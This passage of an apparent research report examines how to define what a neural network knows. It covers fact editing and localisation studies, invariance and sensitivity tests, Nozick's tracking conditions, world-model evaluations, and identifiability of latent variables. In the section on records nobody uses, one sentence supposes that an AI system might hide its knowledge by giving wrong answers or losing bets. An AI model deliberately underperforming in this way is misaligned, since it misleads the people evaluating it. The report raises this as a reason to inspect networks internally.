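| 10 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 49 | 4.60 | 1.96 |

The estimate is excellent for one dog and poor for 49. This is a problem for the third account, because every dog in the data would be different in a world with three-eyed dogs. Influence functions are better suited to finding which examples a prediction depends on than to estimating the effect of training on data from a different world.

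In neural networks, training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and H may have no inverse, since some changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. Researchers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of H, but the answer then depends on that constant. For a model with 6 billion parameters, H would have 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to use a much simpler approximation. The natural way to check the result is to retrain the model, but this is rarely affordable for large models.

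The second hypothesis leaves out part of the formula, because update sizes reflect the gradients but not H⁻¹, which spreads an example's effect across parameters. If H for two parameters has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, an example with gradient (1, 0) pushes only on the first parameter, but H⁻¹ turns this into roughly (5.3, −4.7). After retraining, the second parameter would have changed almost as much as the first, to compensate for it. An example that pushes on only a few parameters can therefore change others too, so the correlation should be strongest where parameters have little effect on one another's best values.

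Update sizes can still help find parts of a network that matter. In a separate experiment, researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and recorded how much each example changed each parameter, which took about 882 gigabytes of storage. The largest changes to one neuron often came from passages containing the word "war". Setting that neuron's weights to zero changed the top prediction in 56% of the cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after the removal. The researchers could not find this neuron from its activations alone. For a neuron linked to sport, the equivalent figure for predictions of "season" was only 14%, and the method failed on a neuron in the first layer. Removing a neuron shows that it affects the output, but not that different training data would have altered it.

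### Whether a fact has a location

If the first hypothesis is right, one might expect to find a fact in a particular part of a network and be able to change it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, using 652 facts that the model could already complete correctly.

They used causal tracing to locate a fact. The model first reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a high probability. It then reads the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls (in this example from 0.923 to 0.001). Finally, they copy internal activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. If this restores the probability of "Seattle", the copied activations carry information about the answer.

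To change a fact, they used ROME, which makes a small, structured change to the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Edits did not succeed more often at layers with larger tracing effects, as they should have if facts were easiest to change where tracing finds them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, tracing effects alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13.

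ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. In these versions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left far more unexplained, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in a version that closely imitated causal tracing by forcing the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt.

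They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. On this view, an edit in one layer can override information that the model picks up in others. They also conclude that tracing shows where information flows, while editing shows where a change will alter the output.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. The earlier experiment used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting those activations in the "true" direction made the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same to randomly chosen sets of 16 heads, it worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the 16 heads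 found by the probes are special.

But the methods for choosing the push and the heads used the same activations, which may have put the random heads at a disadvantage. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit to each set of heads, training only those heads to raise the probability of truthful answers over false ones. Edits to the original 16 heads now worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but edits to random heads often worked just as well. Editing a single head was enough for five of the 24 they chose at random, and none of those five had stood out in the probe test. The original heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model compares prewritten answers.

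Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so a single fact might behave differently, but the evidence that a fact has a location is also disputed. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reassess the thesis that language models recall facts from particular weights that work like a key-value memory and, according to Wang and Veitch, consider it an oversimplification.

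None of these experiments shows which parameters would have differed after training on other data, because all of them start from a finished model. They do show that an experimenter can't identify these parameters by finding some that change the model's answer when altered, since many unrelated ones may do that. *A Philosophy of Model Editing* argues that networks encode knowledge redundantly across many layers and modules. If so, a different fact in the data might change parameters throughout the network. The plan to match knowledge across two models also looks doubtful if chance partly determines which layers store a fact.

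### A model trained only on invented facts

All of this is hard to study in a model trained on the internet, because nobody knows exactly which facts its training data contained or how often. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoided the problem by inventing the facts. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relationship, as in "Mary works at Acme", but uses numbers instead of words. No symbol appears in more than one of these three roles, so facts can't overlap merely because they use the same word.

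Iofinova and Alistarh's main dataset had 120,000 subjects, each with six relationships, and 400 possible objects for each relationship. A language model with 31 million parameters and six blocks of layers learned it to 95% accuracy. Since they chose the objects independently, the model could have stored each relationship in a different place, but they found no evidence that it did. Copying activations from one run into another, much as in causal tracing, gave nearly the same results for all six relationships. This counts against a simple version of the first hypothesis, in which a change to one kind of fact affects one layer, although the facts might still be stored separately within the layers.

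Training just one layer further, in any of the six blocks, was enough to change a single fact while keeping the model's other answers accurate. When Iofinova and Alistarh let training change every layer, fewer than 40 of 256 possible directions accounted for 95% of the change for a single fact, especially in the layers outside the attention heads. Changing ten facts involved many more directions. So an edit can be localised in the sense of involving few directions, even if it isn't confined to a particular place in the model.

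Replacing every object of one relationship with the same object did much more damage, lowering the model's accuracy on the remaining facts to between 70% and 80%. The model could have avoided this by keeping its stored facts and learning to give one fixed answer whenever that relationship came up. Although the change is easy to describe, it was not a small change to the network, at least when made by fine-tuning.

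Two further datasets show how editing a model differs from training it on a changed world. In the first dataset, one relationship's value completely determined another's. If the first value had been different, the second would have been too, and a model trained on the new data would have learned both. When Iofinova and Alistarh used ROME to change the first value, the edit succeeded every time, but the second value changed to match in only 90% of cases. When they fine-tuned all the weights to make the model forget the first relationship, it kept almost all its knowledge of the second.

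The second dataset contained chains of facts such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer almost never changed the model's answer for where she lived. The model seems to have memorised many of these facts separately instead of deriving the third from the first two. It could store only about 80,000 subjects at high accuracy, a third fewer than before, even though the links between employers and towns would have taken up very little space.

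The third account has this problem too. If Mary had worked elsewhere, the training text would also have given her a different home, and the final parameters would have reflected both changes whether the model had learned the connection or memorised two unrelated sentences. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change Mary's employer in the training data, leave out every statement about her home, and ask the retrained model where she lives.

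Iofinova and Alistarh edited finished models and did not run that test. It would take little compute, since their model trains in about a day on a single graphics card. The same setup could test the first hypothesis directly, by training the model twice from the same starting parameters, with one fact changed between runs, and recording which parameters differ.

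## Whether unchanged answers are enough, or knowledge also needs answers that change

A classifier that outputs "cow" for every image has learned nothing about cows, but no change of shape or background alters its answer. I(θ), the set of interventions that leave its predictions unchanged, therefore contains every intervention on the list. A definition that equated greater invariance with greater knowledge would rank no network above this classifier.

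### Whether a low loss excludes the constant classifier

Lubana and colleagues could reply that they mostly compare networks with a loss close to zero. The constant classifier gets every camel wrong, so its loss is too high for it to be included. On this reading, the loss shows whether a network has learned the task, and I(θ) shows which attributes the network relies on.

The reply works for the extreme case. Suppose that a classifier correctly labels a cow on grass and a camel on sand. We can turn the first image into the second by changing the shape and then the background. If neither change ever affected the answer, both images would get the same label, so a classifier that fits the data must be sensitive to at least one of the two variables. (This assumes that invariance covers images missing from the data. Otherwise the majority vote among three redundant cues would be an exception.)

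But a low loss doesn't show which variable that is. The background-based classifier has a perfect score but doesn't respond to the animal. The requirement is also weak when one answer is usually right. If 99 of every 100 photographs show a cow, a classifier that always answers "cow" is 99% accurate.

In 2019, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues reported that networks could score well despite this kind of unresponsiveness. They changed the class-specific content of handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs so that a person would put the new image in a different category, but the network's output stayed the same. Most research on adversarial images had dealt with the opposite fault, in which a change too small for a person to notice alters the network's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues called their finding excessive invariance and traced it partly to the standard loss, which does little to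 make a network use further attributes once the ones it already uses predict the label.

### Beliefs that track the truth

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what separates knowledge from a belief that happens to be true. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement from his 1981 book, proposes that a person S knows a proposition p when

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
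3. if p were not true, S would not believe that p;
4. if p were true, S would believe that p.

A belief that meets all four conditions "tracks" the truth. Conditions 3 and 4 concern only situations close to the actual one. Condition 4 requires more than a true belief, because S must also still believe p if things had gone slightly differently and p were still true. Nozick illustrates this with a case from Gilbert Harman. A country's newspapers correctly report that its dictator is dead, and then all of them falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. He would have changed his mind if he had seen them, so he doesn't know that the dictator is dead.

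For a classifier, let p be "this animal is a cow", and treat the output "cow" as the belief. Condition 3 then asks what happens when the shape changes, and condition 4 asks what happens when the background changes and the animal stays the same. Tracking therefore requires sensitivity to the latent variable that the question is about and invariance to the others. (As Becker and Black note in *The resilience of sensitivity*, Nozick used "sensitivity" for both conditions, whereas later philosophers use it only for condition 3.)

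The table applies the two conditions to a photograph of a cow on grass, which all five rules label correctly.

| Rule | Answer if the animal were a camel | Answer if the ground were sand | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | camel | cow | Met | Met |
| Go by background | cow | camel | Not met | Not met |
| Always answer "cow" | cow | cow | Not met | Met |
| Answer "camel" only for a camel on sand | cow | cow | Not met | Met |
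| Answer "cow" only for a cow on grass | camel | camel | Met | Not met |

Only the shape-based classifier tracks the truth. The constant classifier fails because it would have answered "cow" even if the image had not shown one. I(θ) is empty for both of the last two rules, but here they fail different conditions.

These results depend on which situations we treat as close. In the table, we replace the cow with a camel and keep the grass, although every camel in the data stands on sand. One could equally say that if the animal hadn't been a cow, it would have been a camel on sand. The background-based classifier would then have output "camel" and met condition 3. It would also meet condition 4 if cows in all close situations stand on grass. Nozick mostly relies on intuition about what would have happened. A unit intervention on the shape is more definite because it keeps the grass.

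### Red barns and green façades

Most philosophers now reject condition 3 as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. In one objection, from Saul Kripke, Henry is driving through a county full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to look at the only real barn. The façades are all green and the real barn is red, but Henry doesn't know that colour distinguishes them. If the barn hadn't been there, he might have seen a green façade and believed it was a barn, so his belief that he sees a barn fails condition 3. But he would not have believed that he saw a red barn, so his belief that he sees a red barn meets the condition, although it seems no better founded.

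Colour plays the same role here as the coloured boxes in the experiments of Lubana and colleagues. A network that detects red barns by their colour and outline would pass any test in which replacing a barn with a façade also turns it green, but it would fail if an experimenter showed it a red façade. Kripke's objection is therefore less serious for networks, provided that condition 3 refers to a unit intervention. The experimenter does have to produce an image of a red façade, though none exists in the county.

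A better-known objection is that, under Nozick's conditions, a person can know something without knowing what follows from it. Someone who can see his hands knows that he has hands. By condition 3, however, he doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, because if he were, the demon would make him believe he wasn't. Nozick accepts this result, but most philosophers find it intolerable. According to *Philosophical Explanations*, Wolff's encyclopedia entry on Nozick's book, critics also complain that a person could know "p and q" without knowing q.

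For a classifier, the corresponding claim would be that it knows an image shows a cow but doesn't know that the image isn't a picture of a camel altered to make it answer "cow". That would be an odd thing to say about a person, but for a network it just summarizes two test results, and nobody expects an image classifier to work out what its answers imply. The objection is mainly a warning to engineers not to infer from "the network knows p" that it also knows everything p entails.

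Many critics of condition 3 prefer a condition called safety, which requires p to be true in all nearby situations where S believes it. Becker and Black summarise John Greco's argument for safety, which is that we use the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants, and what an informant would believe in some remote situation is irrelevant. Safety seems too weak for networks. As long as cows stay on grass and camels on sand, the background-based classifier's answer "cow" is safe. Even the constant classifier is safe if all the animals in nearby situations are cows. Engineers usually want to know what a network has learned because the next photographs may come from somewhere else.

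### Different histories that lead to the same state

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar pair of requirements into a test for networks that predict sequences. The test applies to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, as in a board game. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, while two that lead to different states must, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, differ in at least one.

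Earlier tests of this kind checked only whether a network's next move was valid. Vafa and colleagues show how misleading such a test can be, using a sequence model much like the constant classifier. In their game, cumulative Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The model gives each column a probability of 1/7 whatever has happened so far, so it contains no information about the board. Yet on a board with 1,000 rows, its next move is valid in more than 99% of states.

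The next-move test can miss differences between positions. Suppose a smaller board has two columns with room for three discs each. A disc in column 1 followed by one in column 2 gives the same position as the reverse order, while two discs in column 1 give a different position. Both columns are open in both positions, so the valid next moves are the same. The difference appears only in longer continuations. For example, the players can put two more discs in column 1 from the first position but not from the second. For one pair of larger boards, Vafa and colleagues calculate that about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are valid from both.

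They therefore use two measures. Sequence compression checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Sequence distinction checks whether, after two histories that lead to different states, the network finds the shortest continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Since a network usually gives every sequence some probability, "accepts" means each step has a probability above a chosen threshold. The uniform Connect-4 model has perfect compression because it accepts the same continuations after any history, but its recall on the distinction test (the share of true differences it finds) is zero.

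Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real rides and generated turn-by-turn directions on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One set of routes followed the shortest path, another followed the shortest path after random changes to the street lengths, and a third was random. The transformers predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their internal representations also appeared to encode the current location.

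The two new measures showed that the transformers were far from having recovered the street map. The maps that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours. So a probe may be able to read the location from a network's activations, much as the factoring definition of a world model requires, even when the network treats two routes to the same corner differently.

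They found similar problems with logic puzzles and Othello. Their standard for full recovery is strict, since the network has to accept every valid sequence and no invalid ones. A model could fall well short of it and still be useful for ordinary journeys, but the failures on detours suggest that the incoherence matters in practice.

### From orbits to forces

A network that distinguishes two states may still fail to use the difference when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 paper led by Vafa, therefore examines how a trained network adapts. In its simplest version, the experimenters assign a random label, 0 or 1, to every state of the world, and let the network learn from a small sample of labelled inputs. They repeat this with many random labellings D. If φ(x) is the state behind input x and m_D(x) is the adapted network's prediction, the two scores are

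respecting state = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

A network that gives the same answer to every input gets a perfect score for keeping its answer when it should stay the same, and zero for changing its answer when it should change. Neither score depends on how the network encodes the state, but the success of a linear probe can, as it did with Othello-GPT.

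For their main example, the researchers simulated planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer on the planets' positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. Kepler could also predict orbits, but Newton's laws explain them through forces and apply to other problems. To test whether the transformer had learned something like Newton's laws, the researchers fine-tuned it on a small dataset of the forces acting on the planets. It predicted the forces poorly. They then searched for a formula that summarised its predictions. The resulting law of gravitation was nonsensical, and it changed depending on which part of the data they used.

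In Othello, the networks' predictions after adaptation depended more on which moves were legal than on the full position. The networks therefore tended to treat positions as the same if they had the same legal next moves. These are exactly the positions that a next-move test can't distinguish.

A network could do poorly after fine-tuning because it lacks the relevant information or because this way of training failed to make use of it. If knowledge is what a network can use, a poor result is evidence against knowledge in both cases, but a different method of fine-tuning might give a different result. The scores do seem useful in practice, since networks that scored higher also did better on new tasks that depended on the state.

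### What philosophers would require

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed philosophers and computer scientists on what it would take for a language model to know something. It received 105 responses, about half from philosophers. The table gives the main reactions to five definitions.

| A system knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| p is true and it believes p | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
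| p is true and it has a justified belief that p | 47% agree | 57% agree |
| p is among the things it knows, and knowledge has no further analysis | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| it arrives at p through intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| it believes p, and this helps it make correct predictions | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

The last definition is the closest to the invariance account, and most of the philosophers rejected it. Fierro and colleagues think the word "useful" in their question may have put some of them off. None of the five definitions is a tracking account, so the survey doesn't show what philosophers think of the definition that seems to suit networks best. Fierro and colleagues attribute the definition based on justified belief to Nozick, but his own four conditions don't mention justification.

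When asked whether language models at the time knew anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in each group, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists, said it was possible in theory.

Whether a model knows a particular fact can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't. Their strict version of true belief requires consistency with everything else the model believes, so the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals by that standard. It does know this by the standard of useful predictions, because its rule that mammals don't lay eggs is right for most mammals. It also knows it by the standard of justified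 belief, because it could give correct reasons for its answer.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, objects to any definition based on behaviour alone. When a network sorts cats from dogs, its answers may fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils equally well. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule fits better, but Budding argues that this rule would still only describe what the network does, without explaining why. Likewise, passing tests of both sensitivity and invariance describes a network's behaviour without explaining it.

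Budding therefore proposes that language models can have tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes an internal structure that helps cause its behaviour, even if the system doesn't represent the rule explicitly. Davies thought neural networks couldn't meet his conditions, but Budding argues that there is preliminary evidence that some language models do. For example, after researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, its output also put the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower.

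A change in a related answer is better evidence of knowledge than a change in the edited fact alone. But given Wang and Veitch's results with randomly chosen heads, we can't infer from a successful edit that the model normally relies on the edited part. Budding also acknowledges an older dispute about whether tacit knowledge is knowledge at all. Knowing the capital of France seems to require some idea of what a capital is, but an internal structure could cause the right answer without that concept.

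### Records that nobody uses

An internal copy of the facts isn't enough for knowledge either. In an informal series of essays, one writer tried to define knowledge as a correspondence between a "map", which could be any physical object, and the "territory" around it. The writer gave up on four versions after finding counterexamples.

- If the map has to resemble the territory, a map stored in a computer as zeros and ones doesn't count.
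- If it only has to carry information about the territory, a rock counts as knowing about human affairs, because light reflected from people leaves minute traces on it.
- If the information has to be stored at a higher level, as in digital memory, a camera that records all the time knows more than a person does.
- If the information has to guide action, a chart of a coastline never held any knowledge if someone destroyed it before anyone used it.

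The camera's recording changes with the people in the room, but also with the light, the angle and everything else in view, so it is invariant to almost nothing. Requiring both sensitivity and invariance excludes the camera as well as the constant classifier, which lacks sensitivity. The chart is a harder case. A system can know things it never acts on, because tracking depends on what it would do, but a chart gives no answers unless someone reads it. Perhaps we should ask what the chart and a reader would know together.

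The author wanted a definition that could show, for example, whether a robot vacuum cleaner had learned enough human psychology to act on it, which would be more worrying than if it had videos of people in its memory. The author also noted that an AI system might hide its knowledge by giving wrong answers, or even by losing bets. A test of tracking that relies on the system's answers would then underestimate what it knows, which is a good reason to look inside the network as well.

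### A criterion with two parts

The best definition of knowledge in terms of responses combines invariance with sensitivity. Let Z be the set of latent vectors that a test covers, and let φ(z) be whatever the correct answer depends on. For the cows and camels, φ(z) is the shape z₁. A network with response function r knows the task on Z if its answers are correct and, for all z and z′ in Z,

r(z) = r(z′) if and only if φ(z) = φ(z′).

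The answers have to match when φ(z) = φ(z′), which is invariance to everything irrelevant, and differ when φ(z) ≠ φ(z′), which is sensitivity to what matters. They also have to be correct, because a classifier that swaps the labels "cow" and "camel" would otherwise qualify. In a board game, φ(z) is the position, and r(z) has to include all the continuations that the network accepts, because the next move alone may not distinguish two positions.

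For a classifier, this amounts to getting every image in Z right. This differs from test accuracy because Z can include combinations that are missing from the data, such as a cow on sand. Comparing matched images also shows whether a network wrongly changes its answer when only the background changes, or wrongly keeps it when a camel replaces the cow. Real networks will meet the criterion only approximately, so reporting how often they respond correctly to changes in each variable is more informative than giving a single verdict.

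The drawback is that someone has to choose φ and Z. I(θ) requires a list of latent variables, but this criterion also requires deciding which of them are relevant. The shape-based classifier passes if the task is to name the animal and fails if the task is to name the ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty for philosophers who think that knowing something means being able to rule out the relevant alternatives. Recognising an iPhone 6S by sight presumably requires being able to tell it from an iPhone 7, but perhaps not from a counterfeit, and it is hard to say in general which alternatives count.

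Vafa and colleagues could take φ from a street map or the rules of a game. Nobody has anything comparable for a language model trained on general text, so two researchers could apply the criterion correctly to the same model and still disagree about what it knows.

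## Whether data determine the latent variables

The same data may fit two different lists of latent variables. Under the invariance account, a unit intervention can be defined only after choosing a list, so the choice can affect which interventions belong to I(θ), the set of interventions that leave a network's predictions unchanged. Two researchers who agree on the task can therefore disagree about what the network knows because they chose different lists.

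### Height and width, or area and proportions

A small example, which is this report's own, shows the problem. A dataset contains pictures of rectangles. Let z₁ be the logarithm of a rectangle's height and z₂ the logarithm of its width, and suppose that the two are independent standard normal variables (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1). Another researcher describes the same rectangles by

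u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying, so u₁ measures the rectangle's area and u₂ measures the ratio of its width to its height. This description seems as natural as the first. Both new variables have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2 = 0. Because z₁ and z₂ are independent normals, zero covariance implies that u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normals too. No number of pictures could therefore provide evidence for one description over the other.

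The descriptions differ in what a unit intervention does. Changing the height with the width held fixed alters both the area and the proportions, while changing the area with the proportions held fixed alters both the height and the width. The table shows the consequences for four networks that each output a single quantity.

| Output | Invariances if the list is height and width | Invariances if the list is area and proportions |
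|---|---|---|
| Height, z₁ | Changes of width | None |
| Width, z₂ | Changes of height | None |
| Area, u₁ | None | Changes of proportions |
| Proportions, u₂ | None | Changes of area |

The first two networks are mechanistically dissimilar under the first list because they have different invariances. Under the second list, neither has any invariances, so they count as similar. Each network is the same in both columns, and so is its answer to any given picture. The choice of list affects only which pairs of pictures count as differing in one variable.

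The world-model account has a similar problem. If a linear probe can read z₁ and z₂ from a network's activations, another linear probe can read u₁ and u₂ by adding and subtracting z₁ and z₂. The first probe's success is therefore not evidence that the network represents height and width rather than area and proportions.

Lubana and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by adding the coloured boxes themselves, so they knew they could change a box without changing the rest of the photograph. Nobody has that control over the causes of ordinary photographs.

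### Why independence is not enough

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and assumptions determine it uniquely, or up to some stated harmless changes. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is not negative. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ. It is 84% whether both are 1 or both are 2, so nobody could recover μ from the tosses.

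The rectangles are an example of an old problem in factor analysis, a statistical method that explains observed variables as weighted sums of hidden ones. If the hidden variables are independent standard normals, rotating them does not change the distribution of the data.

Other distributions don't have this symmetry. If z₁ and z₂ were uniform between −1 and 1, their values would fill a square, which becomes a diamond when plotted against u₁ and u₂. When u₁ is at its largest, u₂ has to be 0, so the rotated variables are dependent, and a researcher looking for independent ones could rule them out. In general, if the process is linear and invertible and the latent variables are independent and not normal, the data determine them up to their order, sign and scale. Independent component analysis uses this result to separate signals that have been mixed together.

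A photograph, however, is a nonlinear function of its causes. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ by much more than order and scale.

Their result generalises a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For any two variables x₁ and x₂, he defined

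g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

which replaces x₂ by its rank among cases with the same x₁. Suppose x₁ is a child's age and x₂ the child's height. Age and height are strongly related, but a child's height percentile for their age is spread evenly between 0 and 100 at every age, so it is independent of age. One could therefore present age and height percentile as the two independent components of the data. One could equally start from height and compute the percentile of a child's age among children of that height, or start from some combination of the two. A further change of scale can give each component any distribution one likes, so it no longer helps to know that the latent variables aren't normal.

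Limiting the mixing function helps determine the latent variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen found that with two latent variables and some further assumptions, only a rotation remains undetermined if the function is conformal (angle-preserving). But such limits can easily be too strict. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that a function whose matrix of partial derivatives is orthogonal everywhere must be linear apart from a constant.

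### Disentangled representations

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to learn "disentangled" representations, in which a change in one latent variable changes only one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such representations can't be learned from images alone without further assumptions. If z is a vector of two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible recodings f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every latent variable almost everywhere.

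The proof constructs f in four steps.

1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, which makes it uniform.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate the result, using any rotation or reflection whose matrix contains no zeros.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

The third step does what the example did to the rectangles, and the other steps extend it to variables that aren't normal. One can now replace G_X with a process that starts from f(z), undoes f and then applies G_X. Both processes produce exactly the same images. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and a method that receives only images can't determine which list is right.

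Locatello and colleagues argue that success requires assumptions about both the learning method and the data, and that researchers should state those assumptions. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless in practice. Their theorem covers only independent latent variables, although they expect it to extend to dependent ones.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods happened to make suitable assumptions. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder, which here compresses each image into ten numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Each variant adds a penalty intended to encourage disentanglement. They trained 12,600 models, running each variant at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets of simple images with known latent variables. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement.

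The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in these scores on average. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

This matters more because researchers could not reliably recognise the good runs from scores that don't require knowledge of the latent variables, such as the reconstruction error. Locatello and colleagues also took the settings that had scored best in one case and used them in another. The table shows how often the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one.

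| Measure of disentanglement | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Higher scores also didn't reliably mean that a representation was more useful. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the latent variables from the representations, and compared their accuracy after 100 examples with their accuracy after 10,000. The more disentangled representations didn't consistently need fewer examples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets, and added that what counts as disentangled sometimes depends on the measure.

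The experiment is evidence about whether ordinary training favours the latent variables a person would list. It doesn't test the theorem, which is about what images could establish even with perfect training. Models that differed only in their random seed varied so much that these methods evidently don't favour those variables reliably. The methods were also at a disadvantage because variational autoencoders usually assume that the latent variables are independent normals, which brings back the rotation problem. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) attributes the failure to a latent distribution that isn't conditioned on anything.

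### Data from several environments

Conditioning on where the data came from can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the rectangles came from one workshop, and a second workshop makes rectangles whose heights vary more. There, z₁ has variance 4, z₂ still has variance 1, and the two are still independent. But u₁ and u₂ both have variance 2.5 and covariance −1.5, so their correlation is −0.6. A researcher who assumes that the latent variables are independent in both workshops can now reject area and proportions as the latent variables.

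If the second workshop had instead varied the areas more and kept the proportions the same, the same reasoning would have rejected height and width. The second workshop is informative because it changed one variable without changing the other.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that covers nonlinear processes. The data fall into known segments τ, such as periods of time, and within each segment the latent variables are independent. Apart from a constant, the log density of each one is

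log p_τ(zᵢ) = bᵢ(zᵢ) + λ_τᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ),

where only the weight λ_τᵢ differs between segments. The log density of an image is the sum of these terms plus a term for how much the process stretches or compresses space near that image. If we subtract its log density in segment 0, the stretching term and all the bᵢ cancel, because they are the same in every segment.

Now suppose that a second set of latent variables, z̃, gives the same distribution of images in every segment. Then, again apart from a constant,

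Σ α_τᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ) = Σ α̃_τᵢ q̃ᵢ(z̃ᵢ),

where each α is the difference between a weight and its value in segment 0. With more segments than latent variables, and enough variety among them, we can solve these equations. Each q̃ᵢ(z̃ᵢ) turns out to be a weighted sum of the qᵢ(zᵢ). The nonlinear problem has become a linear one, which ordinary independent component analysis can finish if the latent variables are also independent across the data as a whole. A later version of the theorem drops that last requirement, so height and width could be correlated overall as long as they are independent within each segment.

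The segments can be periods of time, patients in a medical study, or countries in an international one. Time order can also help when each latent variable depends on its own past but not on the others. A researcher can then require independence between one variable now and another at any earlier moment, which gives many more constraints than a shuffled dataset does.

Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless for the invariance account. Listing the latent variables in a different order or measuring height in inches instead of centimetres doesn't change I(θ), apart from the numbering. But the theorem about segments recovers only qᵢ(zᵢ), which may not determine zᵢ. When normal variables differ only in variance between segments, as the heights did in the two workshops, qᵢ(zᵢ) is the square of zᵢ, which doesn't show whether a rectangle is taller or shorter than average. A network that only classifies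 rectangles as taller or shorter than average is sensitive to height, but it would appear invariant to any change in z₁² that didn't change the sign of z₁.

### Pairs of images that share a cause

Self-supervised training provides a different kind of extra information. A program makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and a network learns to give both the same representation. In 2021, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues analysed this method by dividing the latent variables into content, which the alterations preserve, and style, which they may change. Under certain conditions, a representation that is the same for both versions and otherwise keeps as much information as possible recovers the content up to an invertible function.

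Both requirements are necessary. Without the requirement to keep information, the representation could be constant and still match for every pair, just as a classifier that always outputs "cow" is invariant to every change. Without the matching requirement, the representation could include style.

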